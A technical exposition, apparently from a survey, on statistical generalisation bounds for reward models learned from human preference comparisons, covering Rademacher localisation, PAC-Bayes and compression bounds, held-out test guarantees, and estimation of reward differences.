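### When the error falls as d/n

The 1/√n rate comes from requiring the bound to hold for every model in the class at once. Most of these models are far worse than the best one, and the fitting procedure is very unlikely to choose them. In *Local Rademacher complexities* (2005), Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson developed a theory that measures complexity only among models close to the best, an approach called localisation.

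Localisation helps when a model with small excess risk must also make nearly the same predictions as the best model, which is true for the logistic loss with bounded rewards. Let ρ² be the mean squared gap between a model's reward differences and those of r_b. The curvature of the loss equals the slope of σ, which is at least 0.105 for differences between −2 and 2, so the excess risk is at least 0.105ρ²/2. A model with excess risk t therefore has ρ² ≤ 19t. Because the loss has slope at most 1, the mean squared difference between the two models' losses is also at most 19t. *Rejoinder* (2007), a reply to comments on a lecture about local complexities, credits Bartlett and Mendelson with the name "Bernstein classes" for classes with such a relation.

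Among linear rewards with d features, those within ρ of the best have complexity of at most ρ√(d/n). Applying symmetrisation and contraction to this smaller set gives, roughly,

t ≤ 2ρ√(d/n) ≤ 2√(19t · d/n), and therefore t ≤ 76d/n.

This sketch omits the confidence term, and a full proof must also account for not knowing in advance which neighbourhood contains the fitted model. The rate is faster because the noise in comparing the fitted model with the best one shrinks as the two get closer, so halving the error requires twice as many preference comparisons instead of four times as many.

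The constant of 76 cancels the benefit of localisation in many cases. At 50,000 comparisons, the localised bound is below 0.062 only when d is at most 40. When the model is well specified, classical large-sample theory for maximum likelihood gives a much smaller average excess risk of about d/(2n). With d = 100, this is 0.01 nats at n = 5,000 and 0.001 nats at n = 50,000. With d = 4,096 and n = 50,000, the formula gives 0.041 nats, but 12 comparisons per weight are too few to rely on a large-sample approximation.

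The argument requires a cap on the reward differences. If they can reach 20, the smallest slope of σ is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the constant rises from 76 to nearly 4 billion. The other usual condition is that the class contains r*. For linear rewards with a cap on the norm, the curvature argument works without this condition because the set of allowed weight vectors is convex.

A class without this property can lose the fast rate. Suppose it contains two models, one that assigns a reward difference (first response minus second) of +1 to every pair and one that assigns −1, and the first response wins 50.1% of the time. With 50,000 labels, maximum likelihood picks the wrong model about a third of the time, and the wrong model's expected log loss is 0.002 nats higher per comparison. This excess loss is consistent with a 1/√n rate and is about 100 times what a 1/n rate would suggest.

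Pukdee and colleagues' bound uses the complexity of the whole class of reward differences, so it keeps the slow rate even when the class contains r*. In their simulations with a two-layer network, the mean error in preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.9 percentage points as the data grew from 512 to 32,768 comparisons. Excess risk is roughly proportional to the square of this error, so it fell by a factor of about 6, compared with 8 under the slow rate and 64 under the fast rate. This is weak evidence about the rate in larger datasets, because the smaller datasets had fewer comparisons than the network's roughly 4,400 weights.

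### Pairs from the same ranking

The derivation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is false for pairs split from rankings. With seven responses per ranking, the 50,000 pairs come from only about 2,381 rankings. We can safely treat each ranking as one observation whose loss is the average over its 21 pairs. This average has the same range as a single loss. Its Rademacher complexity is no higher than that of one pair per ranking, because the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema. The earlier bound then holds with n = 2,381 and rises from 0.062 to 0.28 nats.

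Treating 21 pairs as one observation wastes some information. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, 2008) studies ranking rules that minimise U-statistics, which are averages over all pairs from a set of independent items. Wassily Hoeffding made these averages easier to analyse by rewriting them in terms of disjoint pairs. Pair the first item with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, and take the mean over those pairs. Averaging this mean over every ordering of the items gives the average over all pairs. Disjoint pairs are independent, so K items provide at least as much information as ⌊K/2⌋ independent pairs. Seven responses give three such pairs, although these still share a prompt.

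If the reward class is linear and contains r*, and the responses are equally good, the information lost because pairs share responses can be calculated exactly. Any one of three such responses has a 1/3 chance of beating both others, compared with 1/4 if the labels were independent. The labels of two pairs that share a response therefore have a correlation of magnitude 1/3. Within a ranking of K responses, these correlations together multiply the variance of each fitted weight by (K + 1)/3. For K = 7 the factor is 2.67, so 50,000 pairs carry as much information as 18,750 independent ones. That is much closer to the number of ranked responses, 16,667, than to the number of pairs.

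### Prompts and responses as separate sample sizes

The shared prompt adds no variance in that calculation, because the labeller's noise is the only source of error. In other settings, the number of distinct prompts itself matters. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses data with N_x independent prompts and N_a scored responses to each, giving N = N_x·N_a scores. The scores are numbers, not binary preferences, and the loss is squared error. One method fits the scores directly, and the other fits the differences between scores for the same prompt. The expected score is f*(x, y) + b*(x), where f* belongs to the class and b* is an arbitrary offset for each prompt, such as its difficulty.

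They measure error after subtracting from each function its average over the responses to a prompt, which removes any offset. For a finite class of M functions, let F be the largest absolute value of any function in the class, G the largest absolute score, and s² the noise variance. Let A be the smallest mean squared error with which the class can approximate the expected scores, offsets included. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error is at most

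2A + [ (22F² + 4FG)/N_x + 18s²/N ] · log(M/δ) for direct fitting, and

(8/3) · [ 7F²/N_x + (12s² + 8FG)/N ] · log(2M/δ) for differences.

Differencing removes A, which does not shrink with any amount of data. It also makes the FG term shrink with the total number of scores instead of the number of prompts, which helps if offsets make G much larger than F. But the F² term still depends on the number of prompts. Suppose F = 1, G = 3, s² = 1, M is one million and δ = 0.05. With 50,000 scores spread over 25,000 prompts, the bound for differences is 0.047. With the same number of scores from 500 prompts, each with 100 responses, the bound is 0.69, because extra responses reduce the noise within a prompt but provide little information about new prompts.

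Lee and colleagues also construct a finite class on which direct fitting has a high probability of producing a suboptimal policy. On the same problem, fitting differences finds the best policy with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast in the number of prompts.

For linear rewards, the number of prompts matters less. The main term in the bound for differences is s²d_C/N, where N is the total number of scores and d_C ≤ d is the number of feature directions that vary between responses to the same prompt. This term does not depend on the number of prompts, provided there are enough to represent those directions. Direct fitting has a main term of s²d/N if there are no offsets. If there are offsets that the features cannot represent, its bound again contains A, plus a term that shrinks only as the number of prompts grows.

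Differencing can also hurt. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a single feature equals 2 for a rare kind of response and 1 for all others, and the expected score is an unknown multiple of the feature. Every score helps determine the multiple, but a difference helps only if the pair contains one response of each kind. When the rare kind makes up 1% of responses, 98% of random pairs compare two of the same kind. The second-order term in the bound, which shrinks as 1/N², is about 13 times as large for differences as for direct fitting.

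Their experiments show both effects. In simulations with 200 prompts and eight responses each, direct fitting led to better policies when there were no offsets, and differencing became better as offsets grew. They then fitted linear rewards to frozen features of responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using scores from three existing reward models and 800 training prompts. With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, differencing selected significantly better responses for all three models. At 512 responses, the average loss from not choosing the best response was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower with differencing than with direct fitting. Few preference datasets have that many responses per prompt.

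Binary comparisons do not allow a choice between the two methods. They remove offsets automatically, but they share the weakness that pairs with nearly identical features are uninformative. Lee and colleagues leave the Bradley–Terry model and the logistic loss to future work, so their constants do not apply to preference labels.

### Labels with more than two levels

Labellers can often say more than which response is better. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) consider labels Z between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better". They keep the logistic loss but weight its terms for the two outcomes by Z and 1 − Z. Their main assumption is that the average label for each pair equals the probability that a random member of the population prefers the first response. Under this assumption, they prove that the Rademacher complexity of the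 losses with finer labels is no greater than with binary labels, for any class of reward models.

The proof treats a binary label as a finer label with added noise. A label of 0.75 becomes 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, which leaves its average unchanged. For fixed signs and a fixed model, the sum in the definition of Rademacher complexity is linear in each label. The maximum of this sum over models is therefore convex in the labels, and by Jensen's inequality, the added noise cannot lower its average.

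The theorem does not give the size of the reduction, but it is easy to calculate for a single pair. If Δ* = 1 and any reward difference between −2 and 2 is allowed, the complexity is half the range of the loss. It is 1 for a binary label and averages 0.58 if labellers can also declare a tie, 0.52 if they use the five levels 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and 0.50 if the label is the exact preference probability. Most of the reduction comes from allowing ties. With many pairs, the reduction depends on the class. A lower complexity improves an upper bound on the error but does not prove that the error is lower.

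The assumption about averages is also hard to meet. If labellers choose "slightly better" when 60% of people would agree and the developer records 0.75, the residual has a non-zero mean, and the error does not average out. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response.

The assumption holds in their experiments because they took the preference probabilities from a 27-billion-parameter reward model and sampled all coarser labels from them. They trained two smaller models, with five runs for each type of label. On new pairs from the same source, the Llama model's accuracy rose only from 93.3% with binary labels to 93.8% with exact probabilities, a change of about one standard deviation between runs. On the separate RewardBench test, it rose from 76.7% with binary labels to 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and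 81.9% with exact probabilities. The theorem does not cover this clearer improvement, because RewardBench pairs come from a different distribution.

A second experiment shows that a reward model can be accurate and still have a high logarithmic loss. Liu and colleagues trained on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. Without ties, the Gemma model had a loss of 6.48 nats on new pairs, measured against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities, while a constant reward would have had a loss of 0.69. The Gemma model still picked the preferred response on 94% of those pairs but was extremely overconfident about the rest. With 25% ties, its loss was 0.60 and its accuracy 95%.

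### Neural reward models

The derivation of the excess-risk bound holds for any class with bounded rewards, so extending it to neural reward models only requires a bound on the Rademacher complexity of the network class. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* bounds the logistic risk of neural networks in this way, and clips their outputs to keep the loss bounded. Clipping alone does not make the complexity small. A larger network can approximate the best reward more closely but may have higher Rademacher complexity, so the bound involves a trade-off.

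Norm-based bounds for simple feed-forward networks apply the contraction lemma one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the complexity bound by at least the limit on its weight norm, so the bound grows with the product of these limits. The bound need not depend on the network's width, just as it did not depend on d for linear rewards, but the product grows exponentially with depth. For 32 layers, each with a norm limit of 2, the product is about 4.3 billion. Dividing by √50,000 gives a complexity bound of about 19 million, while a useful bound would be well below 1.

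A linear reward on frozen features avoids the product, because only the norms of the final features and weights matter. The features must not depend on the comparisons used in the bound. If a developer fine-tunes the whole network and then applies the linear bound to its last layer, the bound doesn't account for the other functions that training could have reached. For a fully fine-tuned reward model, useful numbers have to come from PAC-Bayes bounds or held-out comparisons.

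## PAC-Bayes bounds and bounds from held-out comparisons

A Rademacher bound applies the same margin of error to every model in the class, which makes it useless for a fully fine-tuned network. PAC-Bayes bounds give a smaller margin to models to which the developer assigned higher probability before seeing the comparisons. This makes a meaningful bound possible for some large networks, but testing the model on held-out comparisons is simpler and nearly always gives a tighter guarantee.

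### Priors, posteriors and KL divergence

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution over reward models. The developer fixes a prior distribution P before seeing the n comparisons and chooses a posterior distribution Q afterwards. These names come from Bayesian statistics, but the developer may choose Q by any method and need not believe that P is correct. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) describes predicting with Q either by drawing one model at random or by taking a weighted vote of all the models. The bounds below limit the average error of a model drawn at random from Q.

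The margin depends on the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior,

KL(Q‖P) = E[log(Q(w)/P(w))],

where w is a model drawn from Q. The divergence grows as Q concentrates on models that had little probability under P. If P gives equal probability to M models and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is log M, the same term as in the bound for a finite class. Alquier accordingly presents PAC-Bayes as an extension of the union bound to infinite sets of models. With an unequal prior, a model of prior probability p has a divergence of log(1/p), so a good guess in advance earns a better bound.

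For the linear reward in the running example, let P be a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation a for each weight, and let Q be the same Gaussian centred on the fitted weights ŵ. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖ŵ‖²/(2a²),

which does not depend on the number of features. With ‖ŵ‖ = 1, the divergence is 50 nats for a = 0.1, 500 for a = 0.032 and 5,000 for a = 0.01. A large a lowers the divergence but also makes the drawn models worse, because the noise shifts each reward difference by a random amount with standard deviation up to 2a.

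### The McAllester–Maurer bound

Let R̂(Q) be the average error rate on the training comparisons of a model drawn from Q, and R(Q) its average error rate on new ones. The bound compares the two through the KL divergence between two coin flips,

kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)] / n.

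David McAllester proved the first bounds of this type in the late 1990s. The version here comes from Andreas Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004) and holds for n ≥ 8 and any loss between 0 and 1. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives it alongside a looser form that is easier to use. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², turns the bound into

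R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)] / (2n) ).

The proof rests on an inequality that *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) calls Donsker–Varadhan's change of measure. It replaces an average over Q, which depends on the data, with an average over P, which does not. For any function g of the model,

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[e^g].

This follows from moving the divergence to the left-hand side, which becomes E_Q[log(e^g·P/Q)]. By Jensen's inequality, this is at most log E_Q[e^g·P/Q], and the factor P/Q turns the average over Q into an average over P.

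Let g(w) be n times the kl divergence between the training and population error rates of model w. For a fixed model, the number of training errors follows a binomial distribution, and Maurer shows that e^g has an expectation of at most 2√n, whatever the model's error rate. Since P does not depend on the data, the average of e^g over P also has an expectation of at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, this average exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise, the change of measure gives E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ) for every Q. Because kl is convex, the divergence between the averages R̂(Q) and R(Q) is no larger than the average divergence. The developer can choose Q after looking at the data because the only random event in the argument involves P.

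Maurer improved an earlier bound by replacing log(2n/δ) with log(2√n/δ). At n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, this reduces the term from 14.5 to 9.1 nats, which hardly matters when the KL divergence is in the hundreds. He also proves that for error rates the expectation of e^g is at least √n, so this method of proof cannot remove the dependence on n.

### The bound at 50,000 comparisons

The table gives the bound for n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 25%. The second column expresses the divergence as a file size. A model that takes b bits to describe can have prior probability 2^(−b), which gives a divergence of b·log 2.

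| KL divergence (nats) | Equivalent file size | Added by the square-root form | Bound on new errors, kl form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 bytes | 0.02 | 27.1% |
| 500 | 90 bytes | 0.07 | 31.5% |
| 5,000 | 902 bytes | 0.22 | 46.7% |
| 45,400 | 8 kilobytes | 0.67 | vacuous |

The last row, for the linear reward with 4,096 weights of 16 bits each, reproduces the vacuous result from counting candidates. At 5,000 nats the bound on the error rate is 47%, which is still below one half but of little use to a developer whose model has a 25% error rate on the training data.

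The kl form improves on the square root by less than one percentage point in the first three rows. It helps much more when errors are rare. At 500 nats and a training error of 2%, the kl form gives 4.7% and the square root gives 9.1%. Errors are seldom this rare in preference data, because label noise alone keeps the expected error rate in the running example at 11.9% or more.

For a linear reward, PAC-Bayes gives about the same result as the margin-based Rademacher bound. Suppose again that the winner leads by at least 0.5 on 70% of the training pairs. With a = 0.1, the noise reverses such a pair at most 0.6% of the time, so the average training error is at most 30.4%. The bound on the error for new pairs is then 33%, compared with 35% from the Rademacher argument.

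However, the 33% applies to models drawn at random around ŵ, not to ŵ itself. The noise is symmetric, so whenever ŵ mispredicts a label, at least half the draws do too. The error rate of ŵ is therefore at most twice the average error rate of the draws, but doubling 33% gives a vacuous bound of 66%. To get a guarantee about one particular model, a developer can use a prior over a discrete set of models and put all the posterior mass on that model. The divergence is then the length of the model's description, so the bound is useful only if the description is short.

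### Sub-Gaussian losses

The logistic loss can exceed 1, so Maurer's bound does not apply to it without rescaling. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form that covers such losses, then adapts it to policies. The general form follows from the change of measure with g(w) = κ(R(w) − R̂(w)), where R and R̂ are now average losses and κ is a positive number that the developer fixes in advance.

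*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) applies this approach to sub-Gaussian losses. The term describes how a model's loss varies from one comparison to another. Suppose that for every model under the prior, the gap between its expected loss and its loss on a random comparison is sub-Gaussian with parameter s. Averaging n independent losses then gives E[e^g] ≤ exp(κ²s²/(2n)), and with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

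R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + [KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)]/κ + κs²/(2n).

The best κ makes the two added terms equal, and their sum is then s√(2[KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)]/n). The developer does not know the divergence in advance, but can try a grid of values for κ and divide δ among them, which adds a few nats to the log(1/δ) term. Setting κ = n instead leaves a term of s²/2 that does not shrink with more data.

The noise in binary labels is always sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/2, but the loss has a sub-Gaussian parameter s that depends on the rewards. For a linear reward with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, the logistic loss lies in an interval of length 2, so s is at most 1. With s = 1 and n = 50,000, a divergence of 500 nats adds 0.14 nats to the bound on the loss. This is more than the 0.111-nat difference in loss between a perfect model and a constant reward when every pair has |Δ*| = 1. A divergence of 50 nats adds 0.046 nats.

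A Gaussian prior puts no cap on the norm, so no single s covers every possible draw. With a = 0.1 and 4,096 features, a weight vector drawn from the prior has a norm of about 6.4, and the same argument limits s only to about 6.4. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) extends the theory to losses with more general tails. Unlike the error rate, the logistic loss is convex in the weights of a linear reward, so the loss of the model at the centre of Q is no higher than the average loss of draws from Q, and the bound covers that model without a factor of two.

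### Pretraining, low-rank updates and compression

The kl form also gives a budget for the size of a reward model. Its bound is below one half only if

KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ) < n · kl(R̂(Q)‖1/2).

With a training error of 25%, the right-hand side is 0.131 nats per comparison. For 50,000 comparisons, the divergence must therefore be less than about 6,500 nats, so the description of the model must fit in 1.2 kilobytes. A network with billions of weights can meet this limit only if the prior already accounts for nearly all of them.

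The pretrained model makes this possible because the prior may depend on anything except the comparisons in the bound. The developer can therefore treat the pretrained weights as given and describe only the change that reward training makes. Four billion weights at 16 bits each take up 8 gigabytes, none of which counts towards the divergence. The comparisons must not have been part of the pretraining data, which a developer using a public preference dataset may find hard to verify.

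Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, so the update has as many numbers as the model has weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead keeps a pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices. Even the smallest possible LoRA update to a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 91,000 nats, which is 14 times the budget.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, compressed the update further with their SubLoRA method, which trains only a short vector that a fixed random matrix expands into all the LoRA parameters. The matrix is the same for every model, so it adds nothing to the description. They trained GPT-style models from scratch, so their starting point was a random initialisation, and measured the loss in bits per token.

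| Method | Bound | Measured validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| No compression | 70.76 | 4.35 |

Random guessing has a loss of 15.62, so the bounds for all three compressed models are non-vacuous. The uncompressed model predicts text far better than any of them, so people would choose to deploy it instead, but its bound is vacuous.

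*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reduces the need for such extreme compression by counting tokens rather than whole documents as data points. This does not carry over to preference labels, because a comparison of two 500-token responses still provides only one binary label.

### The PAC-Bayes theorem in VRM

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, state a PAC-Bayes theorem for a reward model with latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that the model infers from its input. One encoder network reads the prompt and produces a distribution over u, the relative importance of objectives such as safety and helpfulness. Another reads the prompt and a response, and produces a Gaussian distribution over z, a vector of semantic features. A decoder network turns u and z into a reward. For N training comparisons, the theorem claims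 that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √( [D + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log N + 8] / (2N − 1) ).

Here R and R̂ are error rates averaged over draws of the latent variables. D is the sum, over all training comparisons, of the KL divergences of u, the winner's z and the loser's z from fixed priors.

D does not include the weights of the encoders and the decoder, although training fitted them to the same comparisons. This is a serious gap because Q in a PAC-Bayes bound is a distribution over models that can each label a new comparison, and the latent variables of a training pair cannot label one. The encoders have to produce new latent variables for each new pair, and the theorem does not limit how closely the encoders have fitted the training data.

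The theorem as stated fails for a network that memorises its training data. Suppose every prompt has one good and one bad response, and the labels contain no noise. Let the reward be a single number z with a standard normal prior, and leave u at its prior. For responses in the training set, the encoder gives z a mean of 0.7 for the good response and −0.7 for the bad one, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For all other responses, it swaps the two means. The training error is 2.4%, and each comparison adds 1.13 nats to D. With N = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits the error on new comparisons to 77%, but the actual error is 97.6%.

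The formula also cannot give a useful bound, even for a network that generalises well. The prior treats the two responses identically, so latent variables drawn from it have an error rate of at least one half. By Pinsker's inequality, latent variables with a lower error rate e on some pair must have a KL divergence of at least 2(1/2 − e)² on that pair. Summing over the dataset shows that the square root is larger than 1/2 − R̂, so the right-hand side always exceeds one half.

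The penalty does not become small in large samples, contrary to what Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest, because the divergence D is a sum with one contribution per comparison and so grows in proportion to N. If the average contribution is 0.1 nats, the square root stays near 0.22 however many comparisons the developer collects. In their proof, they derive the divergence for a single comparison and sum over the dataset only in the last line.

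They also claim that VRM has a tighter bound than an ordinary reward model because the latter has "a fixed KL divergence that cannot be optimized". This is incorrect, since a developer can lower an ordinary reward model's divergence by compressing its update or keeping it close to the pretrained weights. A valid bound for VRM would also need a term for the encoder and decoder weights, and would not obviously be tighter than the ordinary model's bound. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect VRM to generalise better.

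The experiments with VRM are better evidence. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the base model, VRM reached 92.4% accuracy on a cleaned version of the UltraFeedback dataset, compared with 89.0% for an ordinary reward model. On the safety category of RewardBench, VRM reached 85.4% and the ordinary model 76.7%.

### Non-vacuous bounds for checkable rewards

The closest successful calculation is in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), which bounds the accuracy of language models trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and code with unit tests. This training uses no reward model or human preferences. The bound limits how far a model's accuracy on new prompts can fall below its accuracy on the training prompts.

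The first difficulty is that a language model's responses are random. Zhu, Alur and Kang write each response as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and a set of random numbers drawn independently of the model. The prompts and the random numbers then both behave like ordinary data. For m prompts, k responses to each, and a description of C bits, the accuracy on new prompts is lower by at most

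(1 + 1/√k) · √( [C log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ)] / (2m) ).

They made C small in stages. They first trained a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, with an ordinary LoRA update. They then trained a much more constrained student to imitate the teacher's word-by-word predictions on the student's own responses. The student's update has 16 adjustable numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, 3,984 in total, which a fixed random projection expands into changes to the full weights. Finally, they rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result. The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher's size does not affect it.

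| Task | Training examples | Description of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits |
| Database queries (SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits |

At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the students' measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Both compression steps were necessary. Training the small update directly by reinforcement learning lowered the bound by 15% on average, and ordinary LoRA on the same base model gave only vacuous bounds, even at its smallest size.

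These results depend heavily on dataset size. The mathematics update is about 5,400 nats, close to the 5,000-nat case above, and with 456,285 prompts it contributes about 8 points to the gap. With only 50,000 comparisons, an update of the same size would add 23 points to the bound on a reward model's error rate, and the smallest of the four updates would add 15. It is also unclear whether an update that small would be enough to learn human preferences.

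No one appears to have published a non-vacuous bound of this kind for a reward model trained on preferences. Existing theorems for such models mostly describe how the error depends on general properties of the problem. For example, LEASE relates the error to Rademacher complexity and wrong pseudo-labels, and *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) relates it to how clear the preferences are. A developer could compute a numerical bound by applying the same compression to a reward model and counting its errors on the training pairs. The calculation would be simpler, since a reward model's prediction is not random.

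### Held-out comparisons

A developer can avoid the KL term altogether by testing the model on comparisons that played no part in training it. The model is then fixed relative to the test data, and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. As Alquier shows, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on new comparisons exceeds the measured one by at most

√( log(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is now the number of test comparisons. With 5,000 of them and δ = 0.05, this is 1.7 percentage points. It applies to a reward model of any size, whatever its architecture or training method. To match it with a PAC-Bayes bound on 50,000 training comparisons, the KL divergence would have to be about 21 nats, which corresponds to a description of 30 bits.

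Hoeffding's inequality is loose here. If the model mispredicts 1,250 of the 5,000 labels, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 26.0% on its error rate for such labels, compared with 26.7% from Hoeffding's inequality.

If the excess risk is proportional to 1/n, holding out 5,000 of the 50,000 comparisons and training on the remaining 45,000 raises it by only about 11%. The developer can retrain on all the data after the test, but the guarantee does not apply to the retrained model.

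The bound changes when the developer uses the held-out comparisons to choose a model. Suppose training produces 1,000 checkpoints, and the developer keeps the one with the lowest held-out error. That error is likely to be too low, for the same reason that training error is. The one-sided version of the earlier bound for M candidates gives a margin of √(log(M/δ)/(2n)), which is 3.15 points for 1,000 checkpoints. This margin is conservative because successive checkpoints make nearly the same errors. Alternatively, the developer can choose a checkpoint on one set of comparisons and measure its error on another set of 5,000, which restores the margin of 1.7 points.

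This correction assumes that the developer fixed the list of candidates before looking at any held-out results. Developers often change the training data or settings in response to those results, then test again on the same comparisons. If a developer does this for 20 rounds and picks the best of 10 models each time, they test 200 models, but different held-out results could have led them to test others. A union bound over all the models they could have tested, about 10^20, gives a margin of 7 points.

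The test comparisons must also be independent of the training data and of one another. If the developer splits rankings of seven responses into pairs and then assigns the pairs at random, the same prompts and responses end up in both sets. Assigning whole prompts to one set or the other avoids this overlap, but pairs from the same ranking are still not independent. The 5,000 test pairs come from only about 238 rankings, and treating each ranking as one observation raises the margin from 1.7 to 7.9 points.

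Held-out and PAC-Bayes bounds can be combined. The developer trains on half the comparisons, centres the prior on the result, and computes the bound on the other half. The KL divergence then measures only the change from further training on the second half. Zitouni and colleagues mention such data-dependent priors as an advantage of the PAC-Bayes approach. If there is no further training, the divergence is zero, and the bound adds 1.3 points for 25,000 comparisons. The plain held-out bound adds 0.8 points for the same data, so allowing for further training loosens the bound slightly even when the developer does none.

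### Uses for bounds from training data

PAC-Bayes leaves all the data available for training, which matters most when labels are scarce, but a held-out bound can still be tighter. Suppose medical specialists can compare only 60 pairs of responses. Holding out 20 of them reduces the training data by a third and gives a margin of 27 points. A PAC-Bayes bound on all 60 gives about the same margin, 25 points, if the KL divergence is only 2 nats. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) compared the two approaches on synthetic classification problems with about 30 to 60 data points. PAC-Bayes was competitive with a held-out bound based on Chernoff's inequality, but looser than one calculated exactly from the binomial distribution.

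Unlike held-out tests, training-data bounds can also help explain why a model generalises. The compression results show that a network with billions of weights can learn a task through a change that fits into a kilobyte. For such a network, the number of weights is a poor guide to how much data it needs, and the size of the change matters more. This explanation is partial because it applies only to the compressed model. Lotfi and colleagues' uncompressed model also generalised, and their bound does not explain why.

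For developers, the bound may be most useful for designing the training procedure. The posterior that minimises it has both a low training error and a small divergence from the prior, so the bound can serve as a training objective. It can also show where improvement is possible. Zhu, Alur and Kang split the difference between the teacher's accuracy and the guaranteed accuracy into its sources. Outside the SQL task, compression accounted for 6 to 11 points and the limited number of prompts for 7 to 8, so better compression and more data would each have raised the guarantee.

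A developer cannot use either type of bound to determine how much the error would fall with more comparisons. Alquier distinguishes empirical bounds, which give a number for the model at hand, from oracle bounds, which compare it with the best model available. A held-out error of 25% might be the lowest that noisy labels allow, or it might result from too little training data. In principle, an oracle bound can help distinguish these two cases.

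## Estimating reward differences

A reward model can predict labels well and still be wrong about how much better one response is than another. But if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the class contains r*, a small excess risk implies a small error in the estimated reward difference Δ̂. The resulting error bound is loose when preferences are nearly unanimous, and it applies only to pairs like those in the dataset.

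### From excess risk to squared error

When the class contains r*, the excess risk is the average KL divergence between the actual and the fitted label probabilities. Let A(t) = log(1 + e^t), whose derivative is σ(t). For a single pair, the divergence is

kl(σ(Δ*)‖σ(Δ̂)) = A(Δ̂) − A(Δ*) − σ(Δ*)(Δ̂ − Δ*).

The right-hand side is the height of the curve A above its tangent line at Δ*, measured at Δ̂. This height depends on how sharply A bends, and the second derivative of A is the slope of σ. If all reward differences lie between −B and B, this slope is at least the curvature constant

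γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)).

The height is therefore at least (γ/2)(Δ̂ − Δ*)², and averaging over pairs gives

E[(Δ̂ − Δ*)²] ≤ (2/γ) · excess risk.

| Largest difference B | Preference probability at B | γ | 2/γ | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 19 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 300 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 44,000 | 2.2 million |

In the running example, B is 2. The sharper of the two Rademacher bounds limits the excess risk to 0.044 nats, so the root-mean-square error in Δ̂ is at most 0.92. This guarantee is weak because a constant reward is never wrong by more than 2. The classical large-sample excess risk for d = 100 is 0.001 nats, which gives a much better figure of 0.14.

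The last column of the table shows why near-certain preferences provide so little information about the size of a reward difference. For two equally good responses, the same precision takes only 400 comparisons. The KL divergence between reward differences of 0 and 1 is 0.12 nats per label. Between 5 and 6 it is 0.0025, so telling them apart takes about 49 times as many labels as telling 0 from 1. Telling 10 from 11 takes about 7,200 times as many.

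If labellers compare a pair with Δ* = 5 a hundred times, there is a 51% chance that the better response wins every time. When that happens, the likelihood for that pair keeps rising with Δ̂, so the estimate is whatever limit the developer has put on the rewards. A linear reward model can do better by also using pairs with smaller reward differences whose feature differences point the same way, but the estimate then relies on the reward being linear over that range.

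### Finite classes

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, bound the error of maximum likelihood over a finite class of N preference models, one of which is correct. The models need not have the Bradley–Terry form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error in the preference probability on new pairs is at most

4 log(N/δ)/n.

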